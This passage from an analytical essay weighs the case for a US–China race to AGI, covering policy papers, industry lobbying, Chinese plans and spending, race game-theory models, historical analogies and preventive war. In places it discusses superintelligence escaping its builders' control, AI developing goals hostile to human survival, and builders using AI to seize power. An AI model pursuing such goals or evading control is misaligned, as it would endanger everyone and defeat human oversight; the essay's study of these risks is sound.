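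Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI project in 2024, was vice chair by then. In August he told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to the Chinese outlet Guancha. The Commission had just published a paper arguing that American companies had nearly run out of training data on the open internet, while China was gathering data from its factories, businesses and robots. Kuiken was promoting that paper, so he may still have been interested in AGI. But a concern with factory data fits a long industrial rivalry better than a race to build AGI.

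The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the second report jointly with another committee. All five of its findings concern Chinese open-weight models. American businesses already use them widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The committees' chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

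In the Huawei comparison, the danger is dependence on a Chinese supplier. China could create that dependence with AI that was good enough and cheap enough, even if it was not the best in the world, so a country could win the race to AGI and still have this problem.

### Good's argument in Washington

I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion appears in Washington more openly in think-tank papers than in government rules. *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?* (Sexton, 2025), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, begins with Good's 1965 paper. Sexton argues that AGI will be as smart as any human, so it will know how to improve itself at least as well as people can, and that this will "quickly lead" to superintelligence. According to the memo's summary, "Building superintelligence is risky. Letting China build it first is even riskier." Sexton argues that the United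 States should maintain its momentum, because American companies that stopped would only leave the field to China.

The memo gives no argument for its step from "as well as people" to "quickly." A machine that improved AI only as well as people do would keep progress at about today's speed. An explosion requires something more, such as millions of copies working at once, and returns to research that don't fall too fast. Sexton also leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one because it could put the future of AI under authoritarian control. Who builds the machine matters much less, though, if people can't control it.

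Sexton also writes that DeepSeek's arrival showed that the intelligence explosion might come with "rapid worldwide proliferation". This counts against the conclusion, because being first would bring only a short advantage if every country soon had the same technology.

The memo's proposals are mild. It calls on Congress to advance AI development, protect people from bias and other harms, and help Americans put AI to practical use. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion makes these proposals sound urgent, but they don't depend on it, and a reader who had never heard of it could support them all.

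In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was redrafting the FRONTIER Act to make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it, according to a Politico account that Lau and colleagues cite. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Trahan treats the possibility of self-improving AI as a reason for the government to find out what is happening inside the laboratories, rather than as a reason to keep up the pace, as Sexton does. Her response commits the country to much less. Reports from the companies would be useful whether or not self-improvement turned out to be explosive, and they might help determine whether it was.

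### What the companies gained from the race

Transformer's account of the race idea collects many cases in which companies and investors used competition with China to argue for policies they wanted. It draws heavily on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the paper *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of the four wrote the account.

**Regulation.** In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race, and its head argued that differing state laws would let China surge ahead.

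**Contracts.** The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive has said that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", and the company has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

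OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including those for faster data center construction and more use of AI in government.

In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

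Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to those competitors, calls the limits "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The policy researcher Samm Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

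That is strong evidence that companies used the idea of a race, but weaker evidence that doing so changed policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. Wang's and Palantir's customers at the Pentagon had their own reasons to worry about China. The personal connections between the industry and government are more direct. Helberg was advising Palantir's chief executive while serving on the Commission, and later became an under secretary of state. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, but he dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, so a background in the industry did not commit an official to the Commission's version of the race.

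None of this makes the claim of a race false, since a company can profit from a fear that is well founded. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. Critics of the race, including Transformer, also have backers with their own views, so rejecting every claim from an interested party would leave few sources.

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it whether or not it is true. Suppose a company would warn of a Chinese race to AGI with 90 percent probability if there were one, and with 80 percent probability if there weren't, because the warning helps its business either way. Someone who thought the race 50 percent likely before hearing the warning should think it about 53 percent likely afterward. Evidence of what China's government is funding and ordering could change that estimate far more.

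## Whether China is racing to AGI

Step 3 of the case for racing is that China is trying to build AGI first. China's government certainly wants the country to be strong in AI, and since 2017 it has aimed to make it a world leader by 2030. But a government can want that without thinking that one invention will decide everything. The two aims should lead it to behave differently:

| | If China is racing to AGI | If China mainly wants to put AI to use |
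|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | AGI, preferably by a date | Adoption by factories, hospitals and offices |
| Computing power | Concentrated in a few state-directed data centers | Divided among many companies and provinces |
| Spending | As much as possible on the most advanced models | Spread across models, applications and machinery |
| Secrecy | Laboratories stop publishing | Companies give models away to win users |

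Companies need to be considered separately from governments, because they can pursue AGI while their government has other priorities. OpenAI set out to build AGI in 2015, nine years before an American commission proposed a national program.

### National plans

China's 2017 plan came a year after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The plan lists "data-driven" general AI models and theories among its research topics. An essay in the online library Personal Learnings treats this as a passing mention, but Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats it as evidence that general intelligence was already a "core research target".

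The Jamestown article argues in detail, quoting many Chinese documents, that China's government wants AGI, but its conclusions often go further than the quotations. In April 2025, for example, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership group, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation takes this as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But Xi did not mention AGI, according to Personal Learnings, and a leader could say the same about other technologies, such as electric cars.

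The Chinese government's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It sets targets for the use of AI devices, agents and applications, which are meant to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it isn't clear exactly what those percentages measure. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, considers the targets aspirational. Jamestown argues that the plan still made "applied AGI" a national benchmark because it promotes AI agents and large general models, but by that standard almost any government that encourages businesses to use AI agents is racing to AGI.

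China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. This is a real but small change. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document. The sentence sets no date, and "explore" suggests that the government hasn't decided how to reach AGI.

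The Chinese term for AGI is also milder than the English one. According to Transformer, it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It could describe a chatbot that handles many kinds of office work, or a machine that outthinks every scientist. Some Chinese documents that use the term may have nothing to do with the race Americans fear. The term's mildness also makes its absence from the AI+ Initiative more significant.

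China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which had a finish line.

### City and provincial programs

Local governments use the term much more freely. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the national science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which does basic research on agents with humanlike cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published measures to support general AI, including pooled computing power, shared training data and ways to evaluate AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI by the end of that year, and Shanghai announced a program in April 2025.

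Parts of the Chinese state are pursuing AGI, at least in name, but much of what Jamestown describes is ordinary industrial promotion. More than 300 teams entered a competition in Anhui, and some winners could get subsidies if they brought their projects to the province. The Beijing measures also covered uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Chinese local governments compete to attract companies, which gives officials a reason to use a fashionable term like "AGI" for their subsidies.

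Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. According to Transformer, he thinks a general AI must be able to interact with the physical world. American Affairs reports that this idea, called embodied AI, also appears in the five-year plan. Good's loop needs only AI that can do AI research, so a country that expects AGI to come from robots learning in factories isn't taking the most direct route to the loop.

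### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies are as open as OpenAI about wanting AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. According to American Affairs, the heads of Zhipu and Moonshot AI hope to do so by scaling up language models. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

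Z.AI also aims to build AI systems that can improve themselves. Its cofounder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that this would be the company's focus for the next two years, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. He also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

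The same post gives the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, they have less reason to expect the winner to dominate, because the case for lasting dominance depends mostly on superintelligence.

These companies are commercial rivals. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin draws on 35 years of building technology businesses in China for American companies to describe laboratories that compete far more than they coordinate. Z.AI earns over 60 percent of its revenue by installing AI on business customers' premises. MiniMax, another AI company, earns about 70 percent by selling access to its models abroad. Neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before those advances became famous in January 2025.

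China's government can still direct the companies when it thinks national interests are at stake, and it has pressed some leading laboratories to make their models run well on Chinese chips. If the leadership decided that AGI was urgent, it could turn a contest among companies into a national program. But Jamestown is wrong to treat Wu's remark about superintelligence as a sign of what the Party believes, just as it would be wrong to treat Sam Altman's speeches as a sign of what the US government believes.

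### Money and chips

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they invested in China. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites these figures and warns that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. The figures also leave out most of what large companies spend from their own profits. Goldman Sachs projected that in 2026 five big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment, about 7.5 times the $102 billion it projected for four Chinese ones.

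Chinese spending may be higher than Goldman expected. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* ("America puts AI on trial, China puts it to work") reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has borrowed $29.6 billion to help raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, 176 percent more than a year earlier. At those rates, the two companies together would spend about $100 billion in a year, nearly Goldman's total for all four.

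Spending alone doesn't show whether a company is racing to AGI, because companies need data centers to serve customers as well as to train new models. Chinese companies also can't get as many advanced chips as they want, so low spending doesn't necessarily mean that China prefers cheap, practical AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scaling and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories because they have so few chips and so little capital. They might choose differently if they had more of both.

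But a shortage cannot explain why the government has left the chips divided among so many owners. A country that had few chips and badly wanted AGI could train larger models by putting them in one place. Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to do that. The city of Beijing planned a much smaller step, pooling computing power from several cloud providers, and China's eight national data center hubs are spread across the country.

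The Chinese government has made the shortage worse. Graylin writes that after the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Chinese companies still needed their own government's approval to buy them. A government that expected AGI to settle the rivalry within a few years would have bought every chip it could. China's leaders seem to have cared more about developing a domestic chip industry, which would protect the country if Washington stopped the sales again. This is good evidence that they did not expect AGI to be decisive soon, though they might still want it later.

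### Secrecy

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that proposed the American AGI project, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen. Publishing attracts users to Chinese technology, but it also gives the work to American competitors, so it makes little sense for a country that thinks it is close to a decisive invention. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see as much secrecy as there was in the nuclear arms race.

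There are exceptions. ByteDance keeps its Doubao model closed, and in early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. A government would do this if it thought its researchers knew something decisive, but it would also do it to protect ordinary trade secrets. Chinese officials also worried that American authorities might detain an executive, as Canada had detained Huawei's chief financial officer in 2018 at American request.

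A secret government program could exist alongside the open companies, but it would need many of the same chips and people, and it is easy to notice when well-known researchers disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

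China also has few top researchers to spare. Qian estimates in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

### China's position in late 2026

The evidence for a race grew stronger during 2026. Mint reports that after Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws in software automatically, China's government was alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. In August Z.AI said it had matched Mythos. The next month China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

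An article in The Wire China calls it a misconception that Chinese laboratories aren't focused on the frontier, citing the quality of recent models from Moonshot and Z.AI. The magazine had earlier published *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). Both articles can be right, because the earlier one was largely about national strategy, while the quality of the models is mainly evidence of what the companies are trying to do.

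The government's response to Mythos is better evidence of what the state wants. The government aimed to match a particular American capability that could threaten Chinese computer systems, which resembles an arms race more than a race to AGI. In September, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

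Official publications also began to discuss the dangers more starkly. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's authoritative theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some readers, jacquesthibs notes, may take this as the journal's own view instead of a change of policy. The article also doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese leaders who accept Good's idea could conclude that they should hurry or that they should hold back, as Americans have.

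On the public evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese state has not made it the goal of a national crash program. This weakens step 3 but does not refute it, since a company could also build AGI first. However, a company such as Z.AI would have the state's money, chips and army behind it only if the government decided to provide them.

### The German bomb, the missile gap and Soviet germ weapons

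Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. Americans had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb, since scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 Germany decided against an industrial-scale effort to build one. In November 1944, an American scientific mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed the Allies how weak the German project was.

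The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience when he learned this. By then the United States had spent most of the money, the bomb was within reach, and officials had other uses for it, against Japan and as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. An American AGI program started in response to China might be just as hard to stop if China turned out not to have one.

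The "missile gap" began with a mistaken forecast in 1957, when the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, according to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. The Air Force based its forecast on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but the Soviet leadership did not use that capacity. Satellite photographs had largely corrected the American estimate by September 1961, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

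Qian argues that people make a similar mistake about AI when they treat China's resources as useful capabilities and its ambitions as achievements. For example, some Americans expect China to win the race because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and more power cannot make up for China's lack of advanced chips.

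The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons program for more than a decade after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, so its treaties and official statements were a poor guide to its intentions. It hid much of the program inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how large the program was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

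The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, but this is weak evidence that China isn't racing to build it, since a government with a secret program would leave it out of a published plan. Chips, data centers and staff are harder to hide, so they are better evidence. The missile gap is a reason to count the chips China has and examine how it uses them, rather than estimate how many it could make or buy if it tried.

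### How talk of a race could start one

The United States built missiles to counter Soviet ones that did not exist, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States did. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the American buildup was at most one cause. But a false belief about a rival had helped to create the threat that Americans feared, which sociologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy.

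*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that American companies' warnings of Chinese dominance in AI could push China to compete. The companies are addressing officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders come to believe that a country left behind in AI will be permanently subjugated, they will have a strong reason to catch up, and their efforts will then seem to confirm the original warning.

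A small change in how likely a government thinks its rival is to race could change whether it races itself. Take the earlier example in which each country gains 10 by winning a race and loses 20 by losing it, and any race has a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each country 100. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, racing is worth −1 − 13.5*p* on average, and holding back is worth −28*p*. Racing is the better choice when *p* is above about 7 percent, so a government that raised its estimate from 5 to 10 percent would switch from holding back to racing.

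If the risk of disaster is 20 percent instead, the threshold rises to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why warnings like the one in *Qiushi* matter. A government that takes the danger seriously needs much stronger evidence that its rival is racing before racing too.

There is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has changed Chinese policy. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is consistent with Werner's argument, but a single remark is only limited support for it.

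In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep restricting China's chips. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold back a rival. A milder statement the next day called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Because Amodei had asked for both restraint and an advantage over China in the same essay, Chinese officials could easily treat his call for restraint as a trick.

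When the Trump administration began calling AI "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation" but kept to "artificial intelligence" in the same statement, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). If Chinese officials do adopt the American term, that may reflect diplomacy rather than a new goal.

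China has responded more clearly to what Americans do than to what they say. Its push to match Mythos followed the model's release. After the American chip restrictions of 2022, it limited exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. That was the third such fund in a decade, so China had wanted its own chips well before the restrictions. The line about AGI in the 2026 plan came after years of American talk about a race, but also after DeepSeek's success at home, and nobody has shown which mattered more.

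Milder American speeches might therefore help less than the race's critics hope. A model that can break into Chinese computer systems would alarm Chinese officials even if no American called it a victory.

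## What racing does to safety and to the risk of war

Step 4 of the case for racing is that a Chinese win would be worse than the dangers of hurrying. A government can't judge this without some idea of how large those dangers are. Developers in a hurry might skip the work that keeps AI under control, and a country that feared falling behind might attack the leader. Nobody can measure either risk directly, so the evidence consists of mathematical models, some history, and what governments and AI companies have done under pressure.

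### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later writers on AI races still start from. (The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.) They assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful and that precautions slow its builders down. The model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* (mu).
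- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, is the teams' enmity.

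When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in skill that dropping precautions seldom changes who wins. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, where neither knows its own capability or its rival's, suppose both start at the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth *s* to the team, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But the team would have won half the time without the change, and in those cases its AI is slightly more dangerous, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5. Lowering safety therefore benefits the team as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams end up at 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster.

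In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together they produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of skill *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
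|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger. A team with four rivals is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

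In the model, lower enmity always makes the race safer. During the Second World War, physicists briefly considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recall that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American project, later said it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. On the model's scale, his enmity was well below 1. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses an enmity of 1 or more.

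The most surprising result is that giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. In the last row of the table, two teams that know nothing choose complete safety, but if they know everything, the chance of disaster is 42 percent. A leader that knows its rival's capability keeps a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk, and would prefer that to losing.

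This gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for racing, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could spend part of the lead on safety. In the model, a large lead is much safer than a small one, but the lead there comes from luck, and nobody has to race to get it. Rendall and colleagues also object that the leader must want to spend its lead on safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

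### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the teams choose their safety levels once, simultaneously, and can't watch one another, pause, make an agreement, steal a rival's work or attack a rival. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product better, because customers don't want an AI that ignores their instructions.

The model also understates the danger of having more teams, because it assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers disagree about what is safe. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious group decides what happens to everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent, even if none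 of them is trying to win.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, at three levels of maximum risk. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe kind. This fits the model's prediction that weak teams take the risks when each team knows only its own capability. But the risk in the experiment fell on the participant who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm everyone else. Players of a short game may also take more risks than the head of a company or government.

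*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later model, reaches a different result about information. Two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Past a certain point, a company would rather stop if its rival soon does too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond that point, because the company that stops knows its rival will follow. If each takes long enough to find out, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

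In this model, good information can prevent a disaster. The two papers are compatible because they concern different information. A team that knows how close its rival is has a reason to hurry, but if it knows the rival has stopped, it has a reason to stop too.

Even that kind of information can backfire. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival would never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, faster detection may at first make things worse, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes a stable outcome again.

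### When a country would rather hold back

Governments also have to decide whether to race at all. Suppose the United States and China value the outcomes the same way: 100 for winning, 70 if both hold back, 20 if the rival wins, and 0 if anyone loses control of a superintelligence. If both race, each is equally likely to win. In the tables below, the first number is the average result for the United States, and the second is for China.

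If the builder has a 10 percent chance of losing control:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 70, 70 | 18, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

If the builder has a 40 percent chance of losing control:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 70, 70 | 12, 60 |
| **US races** | 60, 12 | 36, 36 |

At 10 percent, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by racing whatever the other does. At 40 percent, racing alone brings only 60, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare. It is the same game as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

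The two tables differ only in the chance of losing control, and the game changes when that chance passes 30 percent. The threshold depends on what governments value. If a country is content with the present and values mutual restraint at 90 instead of 70, the threshold falls to 10 percent. It also falls to 10 percent if a government values losing control at −200 because it considers extinction far worse than defeat.

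*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent chance that racing ends in catastrophe, based on surveys in which many AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. With the values in the tables, a 15 percent chance still leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is valued at −200 instead, the same chance puts them in a stag hunt. People who agree on the chance of catastrophe can therefore disagree about which game the two countries are in, because they disagree about how bad losing control would be.

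One government's confidence that it can keep control of AGI is enough to cause a race. If American leaders believe the chance of losing control is 10 percent and Chinese leaders believe it is 40 percent, the United States will race whatever China does. China, knowing this, will race too, because it expects a payoff of 36 from racing and only 12 from holding back.

Some heads of AI companies describe their own situation as a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favor a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. It is weak evidence of what either man would do, because nobody expects a pause and they are unlikely to have to act on their answers.

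Companies can slow down without giving up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In the model, AI poses no danger until it gets ahead of safety research. Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year when both companies race, and that safety research advances at half the companies' top speed. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 percent a year, both companies would do better by keeping level with safety research than by racing forever.

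That does not guarantee that they will. At low levels of risk the companies always race, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and holding back can be stable, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. A company that can hide its best models for longer has more reason to cheat, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

### The Manhattan Trap

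Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved very suddenly and could defeat a nuclear deterrent. But those same conditions would make the race extremely dangerous for the country that won it.

If the winner of the race lost control of its AI, it would be at the AI's mercy. Methods that controlled one system might fail on the next, and there would be little time to develop new ones. If the builders did keep control, a few of them might seize power at home and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

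The project would also frighten other nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. That would be very difficult, for the same reasons that a secret Chinese program would be.
- The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. Then the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

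Spying creates a similar problem, because racing gains the United States very little if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

This argument is a strong objection to anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive but treats the danger as small. It is better at showing how bad a disaster would be than how likely one is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of losing control. They write that any "non-negligible" risk would lead a country to hold back if its rival did. But a 10 percent risk is not negligible, and in the tables each country would still rather race alone at that level. However, they count war and the collapse of democracy as well as loss of control. Three independent risks of 10 percent give a 27 percent chance that at least one disaster happens, which is close to the threshold in the tables.

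The best reply is that two countries may race even when both see the danger. Roussel and colleagues support a moratorium on superintelligence, so they have no motive to exaggerate the obstacles to one. Yet their model includes a situation they call "Preemption", in which both countries know that racing will probably end in ruin but race anyway, because each is more afraid of the other winning. This is most likely when the two are nearly level. In another situation, "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the country behind uses the pause to overtake it.

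An example in Katzke and Futerman's own paper makes the same point. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which American leaders consider as bad as losing control. They will go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to 5 percent, they would hold back.

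So the argument gives both countries good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that either should hold back without one. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and think countries could verify an agreement because a project that large would be hard to hide.

### How a race could start a war

States have often gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become too strong. An attack made for this reason is called preventive. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor it believed would produce material for weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

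Rendall and colleagues doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to such an attack soon. Policymakers have never seen a superintelligence, and many will dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over computing that the other says is harmless.

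A rough calculation shows how much nuclear weapons deter such an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will soon dominate it, and counts being dominated as a loss of 80. If attacking the rival's data centers has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project, the attack prevents an average loss of 24. If nuclear war counts as a loss of 1,000, the attack makes sense only when the chance of starting one is below 2.4 percent. Bombing another nuclear power's territory would hardly meet that condition, but sabotage over the internet might.

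That reasoning could fail in a crisis. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it saw clear signs that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. The government would then have little time to check whether it was right.

Katzke and Futerman describe how an attacker might persuade itself that it could keep the war small. The attacker might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and expect the victim not to respond with nuclear ones. They cite *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act out a race to advanced AI and the countries that fall behind regularly turn to military force. This shows that intelligent people can easily imagine using force in that position. It is weaker evidence of what real leaders would do, because players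 know that nobody will die, and a game's designers decide how decisive the AI is.

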